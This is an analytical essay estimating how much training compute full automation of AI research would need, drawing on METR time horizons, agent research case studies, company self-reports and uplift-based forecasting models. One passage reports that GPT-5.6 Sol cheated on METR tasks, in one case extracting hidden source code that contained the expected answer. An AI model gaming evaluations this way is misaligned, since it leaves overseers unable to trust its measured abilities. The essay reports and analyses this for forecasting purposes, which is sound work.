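AI research tasks take a lot of work to write and a lot of compute to check. If each attempt includes a small training experiment of 1e19 FLOP, a million attempts add 1e25 FLOP to the compute for running the model. Estimates of RL compute based on token counts omit this extra compute. Research judgement is even harder to train with RL because feedback on it is slow. Epoch AI also considers it highly uncertain how well skills learned from maths and code carry over to work without clear answers.

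Pretraining faces a shortage of text. Nesov calculates that a mixture-of-experts model pretrained with 4e27 FLOP would ideally use about 400 trillion tokens, while the largest disclosed datasets have about 40 trillion. Repeating text up to five times works almost as well as using new text, so these datasets could supply about half of the ideal amount. A run of 5e28 FLOP would ideally use about 1,400 trillion tokens. His figures assume that the ideal amount of data per parameter keeps rising with scale, and a less sparse model would need less data. If he is roughly right, companies will have more compute than they can use to pretrain on text before 2030, and will put more of it into RL or other kinds of data whether or not that is the ideal split.

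### What each position does to a compute requirement

RL's effect on a compute requirement depends on how far it can substitute for pretraining. Suppose a milestone would take three OOMs more compute than today's models if developers increased pretraining alone. If they increase both stages together and Ord's exchange rate holds, each OOM of total compute is worth 1.33 OOMs of pretraining, so the gap shrinks to about 2.25 OOMs. With the doubled slope, it shrinks to 1.8. If RL has already delivered nearly all the gains it can, the gap stays at three. The two positions therefore differ by about one OOM, which is small compared with the range of the brain-based estimates.

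They differ more in what they imply about software. Ho guesses that efficiency, including post-training gains, improves tenfold a year, but part of that improvement came from the switch to reasoning models. If the switch was a one-off, gains may fall back to about threefold a year. Over the four years to 2030, threefold gains multiply to about 80 and tenfold gains to 10,000. Assuming the tenfold rate would then put the 2030 requirement two orders of magnitude too low, at a time when Nesov expects the growth of physical compute to slow.

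The case for the lower requirement is strongest for the automated coder, because code can be checked quickly and the evidence of continued gains comes from programming. For 99% automation, which includes choosing what to investigate, the higher requirement is safer until someone shows that RL also improves research judgement. If either requirement has already been reduced at Ho's rate, subtracting the tenfold saving in pretraining would count that saving twice, because the rate includes it.

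## Task length fitted against training compute

METR's time horizon measures ability by how long a task takes a person, so it corresponds, at least roughly, to an amount of research work. Loss on text and scores in school mathematics improve with compute, but they don't correspond to an amount of research work. Two 2025 attempts to relate time horizon to training compute therefore seem to offer a direct way to estimate the compute that automated research would need.

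### How METR builds a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite METR (2026) released in January, contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier, and a program checks the result. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt each task six times, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

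METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This probability is one half when log₂ t = α/β, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

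A model with a two-hour horizon can have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on an older task suite. On tasks of similar length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code would often need less time. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

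The uncertainty in these estimates grows with the horizon. The first five rows are METR's values from January 2026, before it corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
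| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the newer suite of tasks, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of this acceleration came from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. That change alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

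### Ten times the compute, five times the task length

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a 2025 blog post, combines METR's 50% horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Its author plotted both on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line with a slope of 0.694:

task length ∝ (training FLOP)^0.694

Ten times the training compute therefore goes with about five times the task length (10^0.694). The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.73, and the author was surprised that release date predicted task length better than compute did. A second fit, restricted to GPT models, was much tighter but had only four data points. Its slope was 0.509, which means ten times the compute goes with 3.2 times the task length.

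The author used the first fitted line to estimate how far hardware alone could extend task length. Running 500,000 units of Nvidia's GB300 hardware at nearly full capacity for a year would supply about 1e31 FLOP, if each unit is a rack of 72 chips. On this line, that much compute corresponds to tasks that take a person about 2.5 months. Tasks that take a person 100 years would need about 1e35 FLOP.

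Epoch AI had no compute estimates for o1, o3 or Claude 4, so the line depends mostly on models from before reinforcement learning used a large amount of compute. One reader pointed out that two models that used it heavily, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lie above a line through GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Another reply, apparently from one of METR's researchers, attributed some of the scatter to METR's choice of models. METR mostly tested the best models of their time, and task length would probably follow compute more closely across models of different sizes, each trained efficiently.

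### Horizon growth proportional to compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ran a version of that test as part of a more ambitious model. Its first equation makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, the product of software efficiency A and training compute C. The second describes how software improves:

Y = F(A × C)

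dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

E is the compute a company spends on experiments. The exponent λ measures how much more experimental compute helps, and b how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/b times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of the company's research compute, both grow at the same rate g, and

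growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/b) × g

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and software stays the same. Between 2019 and 2025 horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves that of the horizon, because it slows software progress as well as the growth of training runs.

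To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share a training method. They measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well (R² of 0.91) over about four orders of magnitude of compute. R² rose to 0.95 when they corrected for the larger Llama models having too little training data for their size. The slope was 0.454, so ten times the compute with the same software gave 2.8 times the horizon.

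This slope gives an estimate of software progress. A seven-month doubling time means horizons grow 3.3-fold a year. With γ at 0.454, that takes about 14 times more effective compute each year. Based on Whitfill and colleagues' figures, this is the product of roughly 3.9-fold growth in training compute and 3.5-fold growth from software. The 95% interval for the software factor is about 2 to 37.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Longer horizons and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

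There is some evidence that the slope flattens for the largest models. Allowing for this increased the forecast delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard two model families as decisive evidence, and they acknowledge that other theories would also predict a constant γ.

The model's most important assumption is that compute for experiments, rather than researchers' labour, limits software progress. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve software faster and faster without more compute. Adding human staff to the equations changes the result little. If compute growth halves while staff numbers keep rising at OpenAI's recent rate, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labour would change the result far more if it grew much faster than human staff.

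Recent evidence gives some reason to doubt that assumption. METR investigated Anthropic's research in 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and as of October 2026 it attributed most of it to AI. This doesn't refute the model, because the model also counts experimental compute and the index doesn't measure time horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

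### From 16 hours to a month or a year

Suppose a model has a 16-hour horizon, and that research engineering needs a horizon of one working month or one working year. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts these as 167 and 2,000 hours. A month is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, so on the first fit the training compute must grow by

10.4^(1/0.694) ≈ 29 times

A year is 125 times as long, which takes about 1,050 times the compute. The other two slopes give much larger answers.

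| Horizon needed | First fit (0.694) | GPT models only (0.509) | Fixed software (0.454) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 29x | 100x | 175x |
| One year | 1,050x | 13,000x | 42,000x |

The 175x in the last column is less pessimistic than it looks because it measures effective compute relative to the 16-hour model's software, so better software can supply part of the increase. The 29x is physical FLOP and already assumes that software keeps improving. If training compute grows fourfold a year, 29x takes about 2.4 years. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues' figures imply, 175x takes about two years.

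The first fit cannot separate the effect of compute from that of software because compute grew and software improved over the same years. For example, Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. Comparing the fit's slope with the fixed-software slope suggests that about a third of the apparent effect of compute is due to software, but this is only a rough guide because the two slopes come from such different models.

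A line fitted this way goes out of date quickly. The author's figures imply that a 12-hour horizon takes at least 7e27 FLOP. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Anthropic has not disclosed its training compute, but Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5e25 FLOP. If that estimate is right and the largest runs then grew fourfold a year, they used a little over 2e26 FLOP by February 2026, about one-thirtieth of what the line implies.

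Horizons have also grown faster than either fit predicts. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January update, estimated that they were growing about 10-fold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. In the proportional model, that acceleration would require compute growth to double.

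### Measurements above 16 hours

Estimating a model's time horizon requires both tasks it can do and tasks it fails. By early 2026 METR's suite had few tasks that the best models could not do, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy." METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The worked example therefore starts at the edge of what METR could measure, and both targets are beyond it.

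In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got three very different horizons, depending on how it treated these attempts:

- 11.3 hours if they count as failures (95% interval 5 to 40 hours)
- 71 hours if METR discards them (13 to 11,400 hours)
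- more than 270 hours if they count as successes

METR considers none of these measurements robust. On the first fit, going from 11.3 to 270 hours requires about 100 times the training compute, more than the increase from 16 hours to a month requires.

The extrapolation would not be justified even if short tasks were measured perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon falls in this range, which makes it an awkward point for any fit to compute. Elsewhere, difficulty is close to linear in the logarithm of human time, up to about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks. A month-long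 task could be much harder than the line suggests, or barely harder than a week-long one.

On 20 November 2026, METR released a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks, alongside *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that GPT-6 Astra now has a horizon of about a working week and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons still grow about tenfold a year, so the expected slowdown has not appeared yet. Starting from 40 hours instead of 16, the first fit needs only 8 times more compute for a one-month horizon and 280 times more for a one-year horizon. Extending the trend by date requires no compute estimate. If that trend continued, horizons would reach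 a month in the first half of 2027 and a year about 13 months later.

### Which horizon would be enough

On the first fit, moving the target time horizon from one month to one year multiplies the compute requirement by 36, and METR's data give no reason to prefer either target. The AI Futures Project, which uses time horizons in its own forecasting model, doubts that any finite horizon marks the automated coder. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation also shows that time horizon is only loosely connected to research automation. On the most generous scoring, the model's horizon was well past one month, but METR concluded, partly from the model's scores on other benchmarks, that it would not enable fully automated AI research.

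Real research work also seems to be harder than METR's tasks of the same stated length. In Naam's comparison, AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI (his adjusted figure) and nine minutes inside Google (Google's own figure). Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some gap is expected because researchers know their own projects and work faster than METR's newcomers. But if a month of real engineering were as hard as a METR task 33 times as long, the first fit would require another 150-fold increase in compute.

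Task length also doesn't capture the kind of work involved. METR's new suite includes a task in which models design evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A fit based mainly on tasks a program can check is therefore more relevant to an automated coder than to 99% automation.

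## What current systems can do in AI research, and the compute behind them

METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks that a program can score. Companies and outside researchers have also begun to study AI systems on real research work, which is closer to the milestones. If a model cannot reach a milestone, its training compute was not enough with the methods its developer used. But the most informative tests of research ability involve newer models whose compute the developers keep secret, and public compute estimates mostly cover older models.

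### Training compute of released models

OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute in 2020. For later models, analysts estimate it from what they know about the developer's chips and the length of the training run. In the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), xAI's Grok 3 was the first model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Basis |
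|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3e23 FLOP | OpenAI's own figure |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 2e25 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | above 1e26 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5e26 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |

A larger training run does not always produce a better model. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, or about 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the training compute of the largest runs was growing 4.6-fold a year. If that growth had continued, leading runs in October 2026 would have used about 6e26 FLOP starting from GPT-5, or 3e27 FLOP starting from Grok 4. These figures are extrapolations and do not describe any particular model.

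Compute estimates are much harder to find for the closed models of 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures' analysis of the sudden improvement with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. Leaked information placed Mythos Preview in a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models, so a larger training run may explain part of the jump. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but this does not rule out one unusually large model.

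### Two research projects that agents failed

The most direct public test of research ability is a pair of case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model for tables has changed in character.

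An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of two questions for six days, with web access, $3,000 for model usage and separate credits for GPU experiments. The original authors then graded its papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents read the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to remove only one technical obstacle, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

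The research failed after the hypothesis stage. The agents' opening hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropped them when the first results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers that the agents consulted found many of the same faults as the human authors did, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

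Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, to check that their setup had not caused the earlier mistakes. The agent found a better dataset but made most of the same mistakes, and it ran out of money after just over two days.

Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, which they disclose. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. I would still put weight on the result, since the faults the graders listed are basic.

 

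Agents do far better when a program can score the result. In training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, nine Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap while two human researchers recovered 23%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Small research decisions may also be within reach. The news site gentic.news reports, from Anthropic's data, that the company's best model chose a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The agents in the case studies could not recognise that a week's work should be thrown away, which is harder than choosing a good next step. On this evidence, current systems are much closer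 to an automated coder than to 99% automation.

It is unclear how much this gap would slow a leading company. Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know how much of the work at such companies is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement of well-defined scores.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about themselves

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

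In the same post, OpenAI reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. It adds that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so tasks of a few days probably need more still. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out uncertain outcomes. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. The claim to have an intern is plausible on OpenAI's definition, but that definition leaves the choice of problem and much of the supervision to people.

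Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. This is AL4 on the scale Anthropic uses, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of the task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

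Anthropic built this index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A consistent bias in the ratings would distort the level more than the trend, but the bias may not have been consistent, because Anthropic's models changed between February and August.

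The index doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no human time and nothing else changed, research labour would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). People still spend time supervising that work, which lowers the figure, but AI also helps with most of the remaining work, which raises it.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026, measured results rather than work. Benchmark scores showed a 1.9-fold acceleration, but METR put the true acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times and estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the 1.9-fold and 80% figures are taken literally, progress without AI help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace, so AI made it about 1.6 times as fast as it would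 otherwise have been.

Anthropic itself had not reported a sustained doubling. It estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the commentator thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and 1.7 times in its card for Haiku 5.5. METR's number is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August and concluded that it understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

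Outsiders cannot check most of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in research ability. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

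### Why measurements of coding uplift differ

Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers range from almost nothing to about 12x. The lowest, 1.04x to 1.2x, comes from METR's 2026 study, whose participants included too few AI enthusiasts. At Anthropic, the 30 heaviest users of its programming tool gave a median estimate of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, staff gave an average of 4x for Mythos Preview seven months later. The Indian Express reports that by October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated a speedup of about 12x, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

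Some of the rise from 1.25x to 4x may be real, because the models improved. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first survey covered only heavy users, the second covered a broader group, and they used different kinds of average.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a critique of an Anthropic risk report, METR cites this kind of difficulty as a reason to distrust staff surveys and regards the informal polls behind the 12x figure as very weak evidence.

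The studies may also be measuring different things. A programmer with AI may produce four times as much code, but part of that is work nobody would have done by hand, so the value of the output rises by less. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The company also found that human code review had become the constraint, with much of that code waiting for a person to read it.

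The formula from the first section, uplift = 1/(1 − *f*), gives the share of tasks *f* that AI would have to do, without using any human time, to produce each uplift figure.

| Estimate | Uplift | Implied share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2026 study | 1.04x to 1.2x | 4% to 17% |
| Anthropic's heaviest users, Sonnet 4.5 | 1.25x | 20% |
| Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate, all AI research labour | 1.7x | 41% |
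| Daniel Kokotajlo's median | 2x | 50% |
| Anthropic staff, Mythos Preview | 4x | 75% |
| Anthropic staff, best internal model, October 2026 | 12x | 92% |

METR's findings at Anthropic make the extreme estimates of uplift hard to believe for late 2026. If AI made research progress 1.6 times as fast, programmers there were almost certainly gaining more than 4%, unless AI helped mainly in some other way. An uplift of 12x fits that pace only if computing power or human decisions severely limited research. An uplift of 2x to 4x fits both kinds of evidence best, although the low end of METR's range for the acceleration would allow a smaller uplift.

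### A lower bound, and a starting level of automation

Grok 4, trained with about 5e26 FLOP, could not replace a company's programmers, so that much compute was not enough for an automated coder with xAI's 2025 methods. With software gains of three to ten times a year, this equals 1e29 to 5e31 effective FLOP in 2020 terms, and any estimate below that range is too low. That rules out the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, 1e28. Kokotajlo's early figure of 3e29 for AGI could be high enough only if software improved by less than about 3.6 times a year.

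The bound depends on how well the developer used its compute. xAI split Grok 4's training compute about equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which may have been far from the best division. A better method might produce a much more capable model with 5e26 FLOP. Anthropic's unreleased models of October 2026 also fall short of replacing people, since staff use them mainly as assistants. They would give a tighter bound if Anthropic disclosed their training compute.

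Partial automation gives a limit in the other direction. On the most generous reading of Davidson's model, automating half of research tasks would take 4e32 FLOP with 2020 software. If AI now does half of AI research tasks, and its training took no more than the 3e27 FLOP extrapolated above, the two figures agree only if software has become about seven times as efficient every year since 2020. If progress was slower, Davidson's threshold was too high, unless AI does much less than half of the work.

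For forecasting, the share of work that AI does today matters as much as the bound, because models calibrated on how much AI already speeds up programmers start from that share. It is at most 17% if the forecaster trusts METR's study, and 75% if they trust what Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026.

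## Models calibrated on the speed-up AI already gives programmers

A forecaster can use the speed-up AI gives programmers today, and how fast it is growing, to estimate how much more effective compute it would take for AI to replace a company's programmers. The AI Futures Project's current model and a smaller one by Thomas Kwa both work this way. Because they measure the requirement relative to today's AI models, they don't need comparisons with the brain or Cotra's anchors, but their answers can be no more accurate than their estimates of the current speed-up.

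### Starting from time horizons

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model simulates a leading AI company whose computing power and staff grow along projected paths. The company gets an automated coder when its effective compute passes a threshold. The forecasters set that threshold using METR's time horizons. They combined the trend of horizons by release date with simulated growth in effective compute over the same period to get horizons as a function of effective compute. They then extended that curve to the horizon they guessed an automated coder would need.

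The required horizon is a very loose guess. In December, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether it would take a 100-year horizon. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the shape of the horizon growth curve. The forecasters expect horizons to become infinite eventually, so they think each doubling should take less effective compute than the one before. They call this superexponential growth, and one parameter controls how much the compute needed falls with each doubling.

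Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. A one-month horizon is 3.4 doublings away, which takes about 14 months at a steady pace and 12 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A horizon of 100 working years is 13.6 doublings away, which takes 54 months at a steady pace but only 30 if the doublings shorten. With shortening doublings, even an infinite horizon would arrive within 40 months. The rate at which doublings shorten therefore dominates the result when the required horizon is long, but hardly matters when it is short.

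Kwa reports that changing this parameter alone could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo switched to a steady exponential and kept his other settings, his date moved five years later, to 2034. A reader who tried the same switch on the project's website got 2042. Kokotajlo also found that a steady exponential with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, gives 2030. He leaned against treating the recent acceleration as evidence of superexponential growth, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too and a plausible cause was the companies' rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which they could not sustain.

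The conversion from dates to effective compute contained a subtler error. Until August 2026, the forecasters assumed that current progress was as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. As AI began to speed up the work, they therefore underestimated how fast effective compute was growing, and so how much of it each recent gain in horizon had required. This made the model's forecast date for the automated coder too early. The forecasters now include AI's contribution when they simulate past progress.

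### Starting from coding uplift

In the August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe two other ways to set the requirement and give most weight to coding uplift. They consider it much clearer what uplift an automated coder corresponds to than what time horizon. They also published a simple version with three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates are:

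- present-day uplift of 2x
- a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1)
- an uplift of 20x at the automated coder

Uplift minus one doubles every five months. We subtract one because an uplift of 1x means no help. The result is 1 today and 19 at the automated coder, a rise that takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

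The five-month doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose 12-fold, doubling about every two months. But the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Anthropic's long-term trend predicted. Correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, which Kokotajlo raised to five in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

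Kokotajlo argues that staff who overestimate their uplift don't distort the doubling time unless their bias is growing. That is true if they exaggerate the gain (the uplift minus 1) by a constant factor. His argument is less safe when the starting uplift is close to 1x, because small errors in it then change the growth a lot. If the true uplift in the earlier survey was 1.5x, the gain grew sixfold in seven months instead of 12-fold, and if it was 1.1x, the gain grew 30-fold.

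Changing one input at a time gives the following dates.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 32x needed instead of 20x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.04x (low end of METR's study) | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift now 1.2x (high end of METR's study) | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
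| Uplift now 4x (Anthropic's staff) | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |

The required uplift affects the forecast least. Disagreement about it shifts the predicted date by a few months, which supports using uplift instead of time horizon, where disagreement can shift the date by decades. Present-day uplift and its growth rate matter more, and both are hard to measure.

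The word "uplift" is also ambiguous. In the AI Futures Model, an uplift of 2x is worth the same as having twice as many software engineers. Kokotajlo notes that the gain in speed is roughly the square root of the uplift, so 2x means work goes about 1.4 times as fast. If an employee who reports 4x means that projects finish four times as fast, the equivalent uplift in the model is about 16x.

### How the full model turns uplift into a requirement

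The 32x in the table is the median from the full model, which calculates uplift from the share of coding that AI automates. That share rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve, which the forecasters define by three quantities: the uplift today, how widely tasks vary in difficulty, and the level of ability at which AI can do all of them. The other methods use time horizons or revenue to set the third quantity. In the uplift method, the forecasters specify how fast uplift is growing today, and the third quantity follows from that and the other two.

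One reader doubted that any speed-up could show when a company would dismiss its programmers, because a speed-up of any size only multiplies people's work and produces nothing without them. The reader wanted evidence of AI working independently, and thought it should count for much more than evidence of faster programmers.

The objection is correct for a curve that only approaches 100%. If AI instantly does 95% of the tasks, programmers become 20 times as productive, but the last 5% never gets done without them. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by letting its curve level off at 105%, so that it passes 100% at a finite amount of effective compute. The forecasters chose this because, with a ceiling of exactly 100%, humans would always do some important coding tasks better than AI, which they think is unrealistic.

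Kwa considers the 105% ceiling somewhat arbitrary, and the choice affects the compute requirement. A curve with a ceiling of 105% passes 100% at the point where a curve with a ceiling of 100% would reach 95%, which corresponds to an uplift of about 21x if human work is the only bottleneck. That is close to Kokotajlo's 20x, though the agreement may be a coincidence. The uplift would be about 100x with a ceiling of 101% and 11x with a ceiling of 110%. At Kokotajlo's rate of growth, lowering the ceiling from 110% to 101% would raise the requirement by about 1.4 orders of magnitude. Present-day data can't show which ceiling is right, because the choice concerns the last few tasks, and Anthropic's own index rated none of the company's work as fully autonomous in August 2026.

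The full model also predicts more uplift from partial automation than the simple formula does, because it lets extra AI work on easy tasks make up for a little of the missing work on hard ones. With the amount of substitution the forecasters assume, and unlimited AI labour, uplift could be as high as 1/(1 − *f*)^1.5. A 2x uplift would then require automating 37% of tasks instead of 50%.

### Revenue, and the link to the Epoch Capabilities Index

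In the third method, the forecasters fit the leading AI developer's annual revenue as an exponential function of ability, guess the revenue a developer with an automated coder would have, and use the fitted curve to find the corresponding ability.

They measure ability with the ECI, currently 161 and rising by 15 points a year, and tie it to effective compute with a formula:

ECI = 161 + 15 × (log(E ÷ E_now) ÷ log g)

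E is effective compute, E_now is its value for the best model in August 2026, and g is the factor by which it grows in a year. The number of points each OOM adds depends on g. Kwa uses 13-fold growth a year, which is 1.1 OOMs, so each OOM adds about 13.5 points. If effective compute is instead growing 45-fold a year, each OOM adds only nine points.

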